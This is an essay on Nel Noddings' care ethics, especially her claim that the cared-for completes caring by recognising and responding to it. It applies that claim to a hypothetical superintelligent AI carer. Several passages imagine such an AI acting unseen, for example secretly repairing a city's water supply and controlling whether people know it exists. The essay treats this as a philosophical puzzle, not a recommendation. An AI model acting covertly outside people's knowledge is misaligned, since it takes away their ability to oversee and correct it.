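# Noddings' reciprocity condition and whether an unacknowledged superintelligent carer still cares

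## Care ethics, and what an unacknowledged carer would be

Care ethics is a moral theory that takes caring relationships between particular people as the starting point of morality. It took shape in the 1980s as a rival to the older theories of Kantian ethics, which derives duties from principles that bind every rational person, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much total welfare they produce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, most accounts trace the theory to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings.

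Noddings added that a caring relation exists only if the person cared for in some way receives the care as care, a claim care ethicists still dispute. This condition looks modest among human beings, since most people know who looks after them. It is much harder to apply to a carer so capable that it could look after people without their ever finding out.

### Relations before rules

Gilligan came to the subject through a problem in developmental psychology. Her mentor at Harvard, Lawrence Kohlberg, had sorted moral reasoning into six stages, from self-centred thinking to abstract principles of justice, and girls scored below boys on his scale. *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares two bright eleven-year-olds' answers to one of Kohlberg's test stories. In the story, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would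 save his wife's life, and the druggist will not lower the price. The children were asked whether Heinz should steal it.

Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money. He thought of the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy said no, though she did not think the wife should die either. Heinz might go to jail, she said, and then he couldn't get the drug if his wife fell ill again. She thought he should borrow the money or keep talking with the druggist until they found another way. Kohlberg's scoring put Amy a full stage below Jake. Gilligan blamed the scale. She thought Amy took it for granted that Heinz must act and was working out how, and that Amy saw a world held together by human connection more than by rules.

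Two children cannot prove anything about boys and girls in general, and Gilligan did not offer them as proof. Critics have faulted her wider studies for narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges. In *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, Gilligan (2014) wrote that the "different voice" is simply a human voice. The philosophical claim does not depend on which sex reasons like Amy.

Noddings, who had taught school mathematics, complained that moral philosophers argued as if ethics were geometry. In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) gives two main reasons for distrusting principles. Real situations are rarely alike enough for one rule to settle them all, and people who hold a precious principle can do terrible things to those who do not share it and feel righteous. In one of her examples, a mother lets her son miss school for something they both think worthwhile. The school punishes any absence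 not due to illness or a death, so she writes that he was ill. Noddings declines to justify the lie, because justifying each breach of a principle would concede that principles come first.

Collins, in *Care Ethics*, agrees with other care ethicists that people should attend to the particular case when they decide what to do, but argues that a nurse dividing her time among many patients also needs a general way of deciding who comes first.

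Noddings also disagrees with utilitarianism. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, a later summary of her position, she discusses Peter Singer's proposal that people in rich societies owe at least 1% of their income to the world's poorest. She imagines a family whose dog needs an expensive operation, when the same money might save a child's life in Africa. Noddings thinks the owner may still rightly pay for the dog, because she took on responsibility for it when she brought it home. Judged only by total welfare, that choice is a bad mistake. If an AI raised total human welfare as far as anyone could, a utilitarian would have little left to ask, but a care ethicist would still want to know how it related to each person.

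### The one-caring and the cared-for

Noddings calls the party who gives care the "one-caring" and the party who receives it the "cared-for". She refers to the first as "she" and the second as "he" to keep them apart, though either may be of any sex. These are roles in an encounter, and two friends may swap them several times in a week.

Noddings' plainest example is an infant crying in the night. His mother feels with him that something is wrong, rather than beginning by classifying the cry, and she is already talking to him as she moves towards him. Usually she comforts him first and looks for the cause afterwards, and even then she keeps pausing to see whether he draws up a knee, tosses his head or sucks his fist.

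Noddings calls this receptive attention to another person's experience "engrossment". She distinguishes it from imagining oneself in the other's place, which she thinks brings in too much of oneself. Suppose a teacher who loves mathematics has a student who hates it. If she decides that he will be fine once he learns to love it too, she has projected her feelings onto him, even if she means well. To be engrossed, she would have to start from his experience of the subject as bleak, frightening and dull, and ask what reason he could find for learning it.

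The mother also acts. Whatever she was doing or wanted to do, she is now moved to comfort the infant. Noddings calls this shift motivational displacement. The carer need not want everything the other wants. A parent may, for example, refuse a child a sundae before dinner. In the later summary, Noddings allows that a carer may disapprove of the other's project or lack the means to help, as long as she tries to respond in a way that preserves the relation.

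Engrossment need not be intense. It can last a few minutes, as with a stranded motorist, or lie dormant for long stretches of a lifelong bond. Noddings also does not think that emotion fully describes it. This leaves a little more room for non-human carers than the word "engrossment" suggests, although she was writing about human ones.

The infant takes part in this too, smiling and reaching out, or wriggling with delight in the bath. Gilligan draws on studies from the 1980s onwards in which researchers watched infants with their mothers. She reports that even very young infants can tell real contact from its appearance, as when an adult seems to be relating to them but is out of touch. She summarises other people's research in a few lines, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on her account. Still, if she is right, infants are active in receiving care almost from birth, and may soon notice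 when a human carer is only going through the motions.

### A carer far more capable than people

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Noddings did not discuss such machines, and it is hard to say whether any AI could be engrossed in a person or have motives to displace. Assuming for now that a superintelligence could, its relationship with the people it cared for would be more unequal than any relationship between humans.

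Inequality alone would not rule out a superintelligence as a carer. Noddings discusses what she calls unequal meetings, borrowing a point that the philosopher Martin Buber made to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. The patient comes to the therapist for help, not the other way round, and the therapist sees the patient in a way that the patient cannot see the therapist. Teaching is similar. A good teacher looks at the subject from her own side and from the student's, while a student who tried to do the same for her would lose track of the lesson. Noddings thinks these relations can be fully caring even though only one party sees both sides.

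A superintelligence would differ from the people it cared for in both knowledge and power. It might understand a person's illness, or predict his choices, far better than he could, and he would have no good way to check its reasoning or motives. It might act on such a scale that nobody could undo the results, and it might control how much people saw of it, including whether they saw it at all. Parents can keep secrets from a child, but they can hardly raise him without his noticing that they exist.

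Inequalities between humans also tend to shrink. Children grow up, students sometimes become friends, and Noddings remarks that even a small child sometimes meets an adult as an equal. Patients have usually asked for help. None of this need be true of people and a superintelligence. So her examples show that care can survive a large gap, but they are weaker evidence about a gap that never narrows and that one side never agreed to.

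### Hidden, misread, refused, unresponsive

It is easy to speak loosely of a carer whom nobody acknowledges and to run several different situations together. Four are worth separating.

| Case | Do people know of the carer? | Do they see its acts as care? | Do they accept the care? | Does the carer attend to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | No | They cannot choose | Yes |
| Misread | Yes | No | Not as care | Yes |
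| Refused | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unresponsive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first case is a hidden carer, a superintelligence that finds and repairs faults in a city's water supply before anyone falls ill. If the residents thank anyone, they thank the water company. The closest parallel in Noddings is a story about two lovers who are both married to other people. When the woman falls ill, the man stays away to spare her the trouble his visit would cause, and he may resolve never to contact her again, so that only he knows he still cares. The parallel is imperfect because the woman knows the man and might guess that he still cares, while the residents don't know they have a carer.

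People misread a carer when they know that something is acting on them but take it for something other than care. For example, the machine might delay a medicine because it has found a danger, and the public might blame a malfunction or somebody's commercial interest. Noddings considers a person who does not believe that she cares for him, and says that the failure need not come from any negligence of hers. But in *Caring in education* she describes teachers who work hard for students who still complain that nobody cares, and she does not think the students are always mistaken. Some of those teachers push their classes towards goals fixed in advance and never find out what the students want.

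A carer can be misread as inattentive only if it really does attend, since a student who correctly senses that nobody is listening has not misread anything. But a misread carer and an inattentive one could look the same to the student, and people dealing with a superintelligence would be badly placed to tell which they had.

Refusal requires more understanding, because people see that the carer means well and turn it down anyway. A town might agree that a machine's help is kind and competent and still vote to do without it. Noddings considers this possibility when she mentions a cared-for who hides from care or denies it. She also supplies, without quite intending to, a good reason for refusing. In her example, someone cheerfully pays a poor family's rent and buys their food, which weakens the couple's wish, or half-wish, to be independent. They could send the helper away because of that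 effect without thinking badly of the helper.

The unresponsive case differs from the others because the failure is on the carer's side. People thank the machine, correct it, complain to it and flourish under it, but none of this changes what it does. Noddings describes a loosely parallel case in which two parents asked a school to move their daughter up a grade. The girl had read and studied far ahead of her class during a long illness. The school's staff received the parents cordially and kept saying that they understood, but plainly were not listening. Noddings complains that the staff were not present, which is close to saying that they were never engrossed. A machine might have attended to people once and then stopped, or worked out their needs in advance and never looked again. Either way, people acknowledge the machine but it does not attend to them, so it is not an unacknowledged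 carer.

The boundaries can shift over time. If the residents discovered who had been mending their water supply, they might be glad, suspect a plot, or ask the carer to stop. A single system could also be hidden from one group while another group refused it.

### Two questions

It is not obvious what, if anything, a superintelligent carer would gain from people's response. Response here covers anything that shows someone has received care, such as a smile, renewed effort or visible growth, and it does not have to include gratitude. Human carers benefit from it fairly clearly. Noddings observes that bathing a baby who wriggles with pleasure does not feel like a burden, and that carers who get nothing back may wear out and start to pity themselves. A superintelligence might never wear out, and it might be able to tell how people were faring without waiting for them to show it. If response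 gives such a carer nothing, then much of what Noddings says about the contribution of the cared-for may hold only for carers who need encouragement.

The other question is whether care without acknowledgement is care at all, or only provision, which is meeting a need without a caring attitude or without a caring relation. Noddings' Mr. Smith pays for his mother's nursing home but never visits, writes or telephones. Most people would say that he provides for her but does not care. His case is easy because both the attitude and the relation are missing. Collins gives a less stark example, in which an old man's house needs upkeep, and either his devoted son does it or a social worker does it for her wages. She thinks the son's help is worth more to the old man, even if the social worker notices his needs just as well.

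A hidden superintelligence would be harder to place than any of them, because by hypothesis it has the attitude but lacks the relation, and definitions of care disagree about which of these matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diemut Bubeck requires face-to-face interaction but not emotional attachment. Collins looks to what the carer intends, so on her definition a boy who wraps a rock in a blanket and asks everyone to be quiet while it sleeps is caring for the rock, though not very well.

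## 1984: Noddings' claim that the cared-for completes the relation

Noddings holds that the cared-for completes the carer's caring by receiving it, and the third chapter of *Caring* turns this into a definition. On page 69 she names the carer W and the other person X, and states that (W, X) is a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, which means that she is engrossed in him and that her motives have shifted towards his needs, and
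2. X recognizes that W cares for him.

The second clause is the recognition condition. The brackets show an ordered pair. Earlier in the book, Noddings describes a relation as a set of ordered pairs, a mathematical term for pairs in which it matters who comes first. So (mother, infant) can be a caring relation while (infant, mother) is not, because the infant isn't looking after anyone. Two friends who look after each other make two pairs, and both can be caring relations.

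To "recognize" care, X must receive it honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. A correct belief isn't enough. A man who knows that his sister worries about him, but tells himself that she is only interfering, fails the second clause. Nor can X recognize care that isn't there. If a charming fraud makes X feel thoroughly looked after, the relation fails on the first clause.

### Why there is no third clause

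Noddings says her definition doesn't need to require that W know X recognizes her care, that X know she knows, and so on without end. Her reason is that once X receives the care, his reception becomes part of what W feels when she receives him. The first clause already has W attending closely to X, so she will notice if her care has reached him. The two-clause definition also covers infants, since a baby can take in his mother's care but can hardly know that she knows he has.

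This reasoning works best for people in the same room. A father might write every month to a daughter who has broken with him. She is glad of the letters and sees from them that he is thinking about her troubles and not his own, but she never answers. Both clauses of the 1984 definition hold, so it would seem to count this as a caring relation, even though he has no way of telling that his care reached her.

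In *Caring in education* (2005), Noddings says that the cared-for recognizes the caring and responds "in some detectable manner". In *The caring relation in teaching* (2012), she likewise says that the cared-for somehow shows that the care has reached them. This later wording restores much of the third clause she rejected in 1984, because it requires a response that the carer can detect.

### Something is missing

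Noddings accepts an awkward result of her definition. Suppose she cares for X and does everything the first clause requires, but he does not believe that she cares. She admits she would be tempted to insist that she does care, and that something must be wrong with X if he doesn't appreciate it. But anyone watching them would have to report, however reluctantly, that something is missing, because X does not feel that she cares. So she concedes that the relation is not one of caring, whatever she feels.

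The carer is not necessarily to blame, since X may be paranoid or ill in some other way that stops anyone's care from getting through. Noddings says the caring is then "only partly actualized".

A reader can accept the observer's report and still resist her conclusion. Most people would agree that something good is missing when X feels nothing, but the missing thing may be a usual effect of caring rather than a part of it. Recovery is a usual effect of medical treatment, yet a doctor whose patient died still treated him. Noddings reaches her conclusion with the help of a premise she lays down at the start of the book, that relation is basic to human existence and the caring relation is basic to ethics. Readers who share that premise will find the recognition condition close to obvious. Those who begin from the carer's motives or character, as people do when they think of caring as a virtue,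 will find little in this passage to change their minds.

Noddings does say that X's side of the relation matters because people who don't perceive the carer's attitude feel handled by formula, like objects. That is a good reason for W to want X to recognize her care. It is a weaker reason to deny that her efforts are caring when he doesn't, and it hardly applies to someone who doesn't know anyone is looking after him, since he doesn't feel handled at all.

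### Teaching, learning and "I care"

Noddings expects some readers to find it paradoxical that her caring should depend on someone else. She answers by comparing caring to teaching. She thinks it perfectly sensible to say that teaching depends on learning, though some philosophers who analyse teaching disagree, and she cites Aristotle's observation that one process may find its actualization in another. Suppose a teacher explains long division for an hour to a class that understands no more at the end than at the beginning. It is natural to say that she taught the lesson, and just as natural to say that she has not taught them long division. In this second sense, part of the teaching has to happen in the students. For Noddings, caring is like teaching in the second sense, and the cared-for completes it by receiving it.

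She claims only that this should not seem incredible or incomprehensible, and the comparison shows that much. But ordinary speech allows both senses of "teach", so we cannot use it to decide which sense of "care" should have priority.

When X has not completed the relation, Noddings still lets W say "I care", provided W understands the phrase as "an ellipsis of sorts", which leaves out words that the listener has to supply. The full sentence would be something like "I am prepared to care, and I am doing my part".

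This definition helps with a case that Noddings leaves unresolved in her first chapter. A young man leaves home in anger, and his mother, believing that he must work out his problem alone, deliberately does nothing to bring him back. After perhaps two years things settle down and her caring resumes its usual form. Noddings asks whether we should say that the mother did not care during those two years. Under the definition, the mother can say that she cared throughout, but that for two years she and her son did not have a fully caring relation. Noddings considers it a merit of her analysis that it allows for this ambivalence.

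Noddings' wording is not quite consistent, though. Her "if and only if" divides relations into those that are caring and those that are not, yet she also writes of caring that is partly actualized, of relations that are not "fully" caring, and, later in the chapter, of "half-caring" relations. Treating caring as a matter of degree is probably truer to life. It leaves open how much a relation loses when only the recognition is missing, which matters a great deal for a carer whom nobody notices.

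### The evidence she cites

Noddings also thinks that research supports, at least in part, her claim that a cared-for person grows and glows when he perceives the carer's attitude. She cites studies of parents who accept or reject their children. Sears, she reports, found few significant differences in how the two groups brought up their children, and Schaefer and Bell reached a similar conclusion. But the children of the two groups behaved differently. She infers that the parents' attitude explains the difference, and that they somehow convey it directly.

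Alternatively, the researchers' measures of child-rearing may have missed the practices that mattered, or difficult children may have made their parents more rejecting. Even if Noddings is right about the cause, the studies concern how a parent's attitude affects a child, not whether the child recognizes it. Noddings also cites researchers who held that a mother's acceptance or rejection affects even the fetus. If they were right, attitudes can help or harm someone who cannot recognize them, which fits rather poorly with a definition of caring that requires recognition.

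### Recognition or response

Noddings says that X must receive the care, then asks what this reception consists of. Her answer, some pages later, is hard to reconcile with the second clause. She reaches it through Buber, from whom she took the idea of unequal meetings. Buber distinguished two ways of relating to things and people. Saying Thou to someone means meeting him whole, while treating him as an It means dealing with an object that has certain qualities and a place among other objects.

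Buber insisted that relation is reciprocity, but he also wrote that the relation can hold even if the person to whom I say Thou "does not hear it in his experience". These claims appear to conflict, because someone who doesn't hear the Thou seems unable to reciprocate.

Noddings thinks the solution lies in Buber's peculiar use of the word "experience". For Buber, to experience something is already to have made it into an object. So a person who does not hear the Thou in his experience has not turned the carer's attention into a fact he could state, but he may still be responding to it. Noddings concludes on page 74 that the cared-for need not acknowledge the care "propositionally", that is, as a statement he holds to be true. He may respond to the carer directly, or simply show delight or "happy growth before her eyes". She calls any of these genuine reciprocity.

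Noddings' concession might be small or very large, depending on how it is read. On the recognition reading, it is small, because X must still receive W's care as care, though he need not put this into words. A baby cannot think "my mother cares for me", but he plainly takes something in when she picks him up. On the response reading, the concession is large, because X's delight or growth is enough by itself. W's care must bring about something in X that W can see, but X need have no sense that anybody cares for him.

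The two readings give different results in the following case. A teacher notices that a withdrawn boy spends his lunch hours at the classroom window watching birds. She moves the field guides to the shelf beside that window, persuades the librarian to buy more, and changes the seating so that he can see the feeder during lessons. By spring he is filling notebooks and happily telling everyone about warblers. He believes he found the books by luck, and he thinks of this teacher, if at all, as the one who takes the register. The teacher sees everything Noddings could require, including free activity, delight and visible growth, and she is responsible for a good part of it. On the response reading, he has completed her care. On the recognition reading he hasn't, because he has received the books and the view but not her regard for him. If he had felt, even without putting it into words, that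 somebody in that room liked him, her care would be complete on both readings.

The book gives some support to each reading. On page 74, Noddings supports the response reading when she says that the freedom, creativity and openness that appear in the cared-for under the carer's nurture complete the relation. The parallel with teaching also supports it. A student can learn long division without recognizing that someone taught him, so if caring is completed in the same way as teaching, some change in the cared-for should be enough.

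But three pages later she describes a very self-centred person. He expects everybody to be engrossed in him, talks freely about his doings to feed his own ego, and grows in ways that have nothing to do with ethics. The carer may be entirely genuine, and he may behave very much like someone who has received her care. Because he responds without recognizing the care, Noddings says that the relation either only looks caring or is half-caring. Noddings expects that the carer may eventually realize she is irrelevant and withdraw. In her summary on page 78, Noddings requires both recognition and a spontaneous response from the cared-for.

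On balance, the text favours a demanding view, on which X must take in the care, at least wordlessly, and must also respond. The boy at the window would not qualify. This is a little unsatisfying, because the reason Noddings gives on page 74 for wanting reciprocity does not require recognition. She says there that X's contribution helps to maintain the relation and stops the carer's concern from turning back on herself as anguish. The boy's notebooks would do that for his teacher. Recognition is needed for X's sake, since X may feel like an object without it. Noddings' case for the condition therefore combines a benefit to the carer, which depends on a response the carer can see, with a benefit to the cared-for, which depends on what he takes in.

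### Neither payment nor mutual care

Noddings makes clear early on that reciprocity in caring is not a trade. She contrasts her view with that of contract theorists, among whom she counts Plato and John Rawls. The cared-for does not promise to treat the carer as she treats him, and he does not supply "consideration", the legal term for what each side to a contract gives in exchange.

The cared-for need not care for the carer in return either. Noddings borrows a scene from John Holt's *How Children Fail* to show how a student who attends to the teacher's wishes can lose the lesson. Holt was watching a colleague teach fractions with coloured rods. The teacher held up a black rod, seven units long, and a blue one, nine units long, and asked what fraction the blue was of the black, reversing the order of the earlier questions. Barbara, usually a thoughtful student, said seven-ninths. When the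 teacher hesitated, she turned red, stared at the teacher instead of the rods, and then said nine-sevenths. Holt saw nothing to suggest that she knew why the first answer was wrong and the second right.

The cared-for gives mostly himself. A mother of two babies told Noddings that when she holds them on her knee, one looks right at her and responds to her smiles, frowns and funny faces, while the other looks across the room. Both are bright and pleasant, but she admits that she enjoys the responsive one more.

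Another mother described two of her children, who sometimes came home late for dinner. The first would see the worry in her face, say he was sorry, and tell her all about the wonderful time he had just had. The second would note the hour, apologize, and explain about the traffic. The second child is perfectly polite, but Noddings thinks the first gives his mother more. He responds to the worry she actually feels and lets her know what delights him, which makes him easier to care for.

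These stories are believable, but they also show a problem with the view. The baby who looks across the room has not refused anything. If completion depends on what the cared-for shows, a carer's relation with a reserved child will seem less complete than her relation with an expressive one, though she may look after both equally well and both may feel it. The recognition reading avoids this problem because a person can recognize care and show little sign of it, but the carer will then have trouble finding out whether he has recognized it.

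### A response that nobody may demand

The carer depends on the cared-for's response and may accept it gladly, but Noddings writes that demanding it is both futile and inconsistent with caring. She says that a carer naturally wants to please the other person, but for his sake and not for the grateful response he might make. Somebody who helps in order to be thanked has let her attention drift back to herself, and Noddings suspects this of people who seem keen to get credit for caring.

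Demanding a response is futile because the carer hopes to see the other person being freely himself, and he can't do that on command. A child whose parents require him to confide in them will do so, but his confidences won't be the kind that showed the first mother what her son cared about. The demand is also inconsistent, because the carer is supposed to meet the other as a subject with projects of his own, and extracting responses from him treats him as an object.

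Noddings mentions parents who "live for" their children and insist on sharing everything, so that the child has to act out a freedom he doesn't have. She also thinks teachers burn out partly because schools oblige them to make students behave in specified ways as a result of their lessons, which deprives them of the free responses that were one of the main rewards of the job. To support leaving children free, she cites Donald MacKinnon's research on creative architects, whose parents showed striking respect for them as children and trusted them to act sensibly. The finding fits her view, though it is evidence about creativity more than about care.

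A response, even one that nobody demanded, is the carer's best evidence that the relation is complete, but it is not proof. Noddings considers people who do not feel cared for but behave as if they were. Some interpret everything the supposed carer does as charitably as possible, which Noddings admires and calls ethical heroism. Others pretend because they can see that the supposed carer is needy. They have then become the carer themselves, and Noddings thinks the deception warps the relation, however generous the motive. In both cases the supposed carer sees roughly the behaviour she would see if her care had been received.

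### Later restatements

Noddings returned to the condition for nearly thirty years. *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, an overview of her work, gives the version from her 2002 book *Starting at Home*, which requires that A cares for B, that A performs some act in accordance with that care, and that B recognizes that A cares for B. The clause about acting is new, but it isn't clear whether it excludes anyone. In 1984 she had allowed that a carer's act might be a silent commitment known only to herself, as with the lover who stays away from a sickbed.

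Noddings also changed the first clause. In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, Noddings (2010) explains that she gave up the word "engrossment" because some readers took it to mean infatuation, and that she now wrote only of "attention". She somewhat regretted the loss, since the attention she had in mind is receptive and has no goal of its own fixed in advance. She repeats that caring requires completion, and observes that this is often absent when people try to care for distant strangers, which affects how much she thinks they owe them.

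Her wording of what the cared-for must do varies more than one would expect of a definition:

| Where | Must he recognize the care? | Must he respond? |
|---|---|---|
| *Caring*, page 69 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| *Caring*, page 74 | Not as a statement he could make | Yes, directly or by delight or growth |
| *Caring*, page 78 | Yes | Yes, spontaneously |
| *Starting at Home*, in the overview | Yes | Not mentioned |
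| *Caring in education* | Yes | Yes, detectably |
| *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring* | He must acknowledge the carer's efforts | Yes, though perhaps not towards her |
| *The caring relation in teaching* | Not as a separate step | Yes, so as to show that care has arrived |

The last two versions lean towards response. Noddings gives examples of a student who asks further questions, smiles and nods, or takes up an agreed project with renewed energy, and says explicitly that he does not have to express gratitude. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings describes a student who happily pursues a line of study that his teacher has endorsed and never mentions it to her. The teacher sees the effect and is encouraged by it. Noddings counts this as acknowledgement, which stretches the word considerably. The case of the boy with the bird notebooks is similar, except that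 this student presumably knows that his teacher approves.

In *Caring in education*, Noddings also describes the opposite case, where there is recognition but little response. Students say of a strict teacher, with some admiration, that she is tough and makes them work. They do what she tells them, but they take no real interest in the subject and escape it when they can. Rather guiltily, they recognize her as "caring", but they do not feel cared for. Noddings puts the word in quotation marks because the teacher has conscientious intentions but no caring relation with them. The students know what she intends, so the reception Noddings has in mind must require more than knowing about someone's good intentions.

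In 2012 Noddings still held that there is no caring relation without a response from the cared-for, however hard the carer has tried. But she had made it clearer that this is not a judgment of the carer. In *Two Concepts of Caring*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Slote, Noddings (1999) says that a carer may deserve full moral credit for heroic efforts and still have to admit that the relation is not one of caring. She suggests calling this a no-fault failure. The cause may lie with the cared-for or with the circumstances, as in schools whose students complain that nobody cares. In her view, teachers there cannot just say that they cared, but have to find out what in the situation is getting in the way.

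Slote had thought it odd to give people moral credit for accepting care, since the carer makes the effort. Noddings replied that acknowledging what recipients contribute may be the heart of care theory. She thanks responsive children, students glowing with new learning, and feeble old people who can do little more than smile, and says carers know the value of these contributions when they stop receiving them.

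## 1984: How the condition limits who must be cared for

In *Caring*, Noddings also uses the contribution of the cared-for to decide whom a person must care for. She argues that nobody is obliged to care where the care could not be completed. This excludes a great many people and most animals from the obligation.

Noddings' account of obligation begins with the feeling most people have when somebody nearby is in need, which is something like "I must do something". A mother who hears her infant crying also wants to go to him, and Noddings calls this natural caring. When a tiresome colleague asks for help, the feeling may be faint and reluctance may follow at once. The person asked can then recall her best moments of caring and being cared for and try to act as she did then, which is ethical caring. Noddings thinks people ought to make this effort because they have known caring relations and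 judge them good.

Because the obligation comes from the value of the relation, there is no obligation where no relation is possible. Noddings says on page 86 that she is not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because her caring could not be completed in them unless she abandoned the people she already has to care for. She may still choose to help. She admits that her ethic looks "a bit mean" beside ethics of universal love or justice, but she thinks universal love is an illusion and that people who try to care for everyone end up only talking about caring.

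The children would respond to a meal and a kind adult as readily as any others, but they are far away and Noddings can't be in two places at once. So her argument depends partly on the limits of the carer, and a carer without those limits might not be able to use it.

### Two criteria

Noddings gives two criteria for obligation, which we can call the relation criterion and the growth criterion.

The relation criterion is whether a relation exists or could exist now. If the other can respond as cared-for, and nothing prevents the carer from receiving that response, she must meet him as one-caring, whether or not she feels like it. Noddings calls this obligation absolute. Where no relation exists yet and the carer may properly refuse one, the obligation is conditional, and she must care only if she wants to enter the relation.

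Noddings holds that shared humanity keeps any two people in potential relation, so a woman cannot escape her obligation to a teenager on her doorstep by refusing to know him. The woman may dread that he will ask for more than she can give, and Noddings thinks this dread is legitimate. But Noddings thinks we may sometimes refuse to enter into a relation with an animal at all, on the grounds that its species is incapable of any reciprocity in caring.

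The growth criterion ranks obligations by how far the other's response could develop, but it does not create them. A child who can only wriggle in the bath will later talk, argue and perhaps care for others, while Noddings thinks an animal's response stays nearly the same throughout its life. The obligation is stronger when the response is more likely to increase and will do so sooner.

Noddings applies the criteria to abortion. An early embryo cannot respond to anyone, so in her view it has no claim of its own, though a woman who already loves the child-to-be may feel bound to it. The claim strengthens as the fetus becomes able to respond, which puts her position close to the US Supreme Court's rules at the time, which varied by trimester. A newborn can already respond, so a mother who feels nothing for her baby must still summon ethical caring for him.

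Noddings says openly that she wanted criteria that would preserve the tenderness adults feel for infants. She thought any philosophy that struggled to distinguish our duties to infants from our duties to pigs was in difficulty from the start, though she grants that this doesn't make it logically wrong. Because she chose the criteria partly to put human beings first, they cannot count as independent support for doing so.

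### The cat, the stray and the rat

The animals in Noddings' house and garden illustrate the criteria. Her cat greets her in the morning and squeaks for milk. She understands the request and thinks the cat expects stroking too. By taking the cat in, naming it and feeding it, she has entered a relation with it and incurred an obligation. She quotes a farm saying that you should not name an animal you are going to eat. But the cat has no projects for her to support, and their relation will not develop as her relation with a child would.

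Noddings uses the word "chains" for formal connections that prepare us to care for someone before we meet them, such as a daughter's future husband or next year's students. A chain also links a stray cat at her back door to her pet. Because she has cared for cats and enjoyed their response, she thinks she cannot ethically drive a needy one away.

Noddings would not feed a rat that came to her door, and she might kill it. She has no relation with rats and doesn't expect to form one. A rat doesn't stretch its neck towards her or call to her, but runs past in what she calls "learned avoidance". She would not torture it, so she hesitates to use poison, but she would shoot it cleanly if she could.

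Noddings expects readers to find this capricious. She answers that her first encounter with cats was an accident or a choice, that obligations followed from it, and that a neighbour who never took to cats may have no such obligations. This explains how duties to animals can differ from person to person, but it is less reassuring in the case of the rat. Rats presumably learned to avoid people because people kill them, so the rat's failure to address her is partly the result of how humans have treated rats.

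Noddings thinks we have a duty to relieve pain that we can detect, and not to inflict it without justification, even when we have no past relationship with the creature. When a creature writhes or pants in pain, we feel a twinge of sympathy, and when we remove the pain, we can see its relief. She counts this as a small amount of reciprocity, which creates a small obligation. She accepts hurting animals if it is the only way to find out how to relieve human suffering, though the experimenter should keep asking whether there is some other way. She also accepts raising animals for food, provided they don't suffer terror or pain at the end of their lives.

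Noddings' houseplants grow vigorously when she looks after them, and she calls them "responsive cared-fors". But she wonders whether they respond to her caring or only to her caretaking, and suspects that they would do just as well with someone who did the right things at the right time and felt nothing. So healthy growth may show only that someone has met a need. This counts against the more generous reading of completion, on which visible growth in the cared-for is enough.

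Later care ethicists have disputed where Noddings sets the limit. Engster (2006), in *Care ethics and animal welfare*, agrees that we have no absolute obligation to care for animals but argues that we owe them moral sympathy and can take on duties to care for them. Brelje (2023), in *More than Humans*, proposes dropping the restriction to humans. Brelje argues that some non-humans, like people, can reciprocate in ethically meaningful ways, and that being a person is a moral status distinct from belonging to the human species.

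### Singer's objection

Noddings knew that Peter Singer had argued against basing ethics on reciprocity. His main target was the view that morality is a contract, in which I refrain from harming you because you refrain from harming me. Animals can't keep such a bargain, but neither can infants, and people not yet born can do nothing for us in return. Singer concluded that we should reject the view, since no account of where morality came from compels us to base it on reciprocity and nobody had offered another good argument for doing so. Decades later, in an exchange with readers published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he remarked that the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought we had no obligations to future generations, was at least consistent, because the contract view implies that we have none.

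Noddings makes three replies. The first is that contract theorists define reciprocity too narrowly, because a baby who could never keep a bargain can still complete his mother's care by responding to it. This answers Singer very well on infants, but not on future generations, who can neither respond to our care nor repay it.

Noddings also says that her account of the origin of morality compels us to take reciprocity seriously, since the wish to be good grows out of natural caring. But Singer distinguishes explaining how people came to have an ethic from justifying it. Even if morality began with the care of young children, we could have good reasons to extend it to those who will never respond.

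Noddings' remaining reply is that an ethic should capture human intuitions, and that one that classes infants with rats and pigs must be mistaken. She denies that this is speciesism, the prejudice in favour of one's own species that Singer criticises. Different species respond in different ways, she says, so we may respond to them differently. Many people will share her intuition about infants, but it is harder to say how much it proves, because Singer's complaint is that our feelings favour our own species.

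Noddings accepts the limit on caring for distant and future people that Singer objects to. She argues that we cannot be sure what will happen to nuclear waste, which may later become a resource, so we should oppose its accumulation because it endangers organisms alive now. Our formal links to future generations prepare us to care for them and give us reason to live conservatively, but they don't determine exactly what we should do.

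For people far away, Noddings describes a chain of trust. Those nearest to someone in need must respond, and if they lack the means they must ask the next circle of people, until perhaps the request reaches her through somebody she meets. She must then respond to that person and trust them with the rest, and her obligation ends there. This is a sensible description of how much aid works, but it fails anyone whose neighbours are indifferent or cut off, as is often true of people in the worst situations.

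### Caring-for and caring-about

*Caring* distinguishes caring-for, the direct care that another person can respond to, from caring-about, which is concern for people one does not meet. In 1984 Noddings had little regard for caring-about. She thought it was too easy to send five dollars to hunger relief in Cambodia and feel satisfied, without knowing whether the money had bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac.

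By 1999 Noddings thought she had paid too little attention to caring-about. Nobody can care for all of humanity, but she now suggested that caring-about is often the only form of caring available to us and may be the foundation of justice. It matters morally because it helps establish conditions in which caring-for can flourish, so a donor has to find out whether the recipients are actually being cared for. She warns against becoming like Mrs Jellyby, the Dickens character who is so busy with distant causes that she doesn't notice the misery in her own house.

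In her later essay on global caring, Noddings moved much of the responsibility from individuals to governments. She thinks that nations should respond to mass poverty elsewhere, and that many people would willingly pay an extra 1% in tax for it. This considerably softens her 1984 position, since distant people now have a serious claim on governments, though still not a claim to be cared for by each of us.

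In *Caring versus the Philosophers*, Slote (1999) counts humanitarian concern as real caring even if nobody ever responds to it, whereas Noddings values such concern because it can lead to care that somebody does respond to. Slote and the philosopher Virginia Held distinguish intense personal caring for people we know from general humanitarian caring for people we only know about. A good person has both, and neither far outweighs the other. She can balance them without consulting a principle, just as a mother needs no principle to love two children equally.

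### If people were the animals

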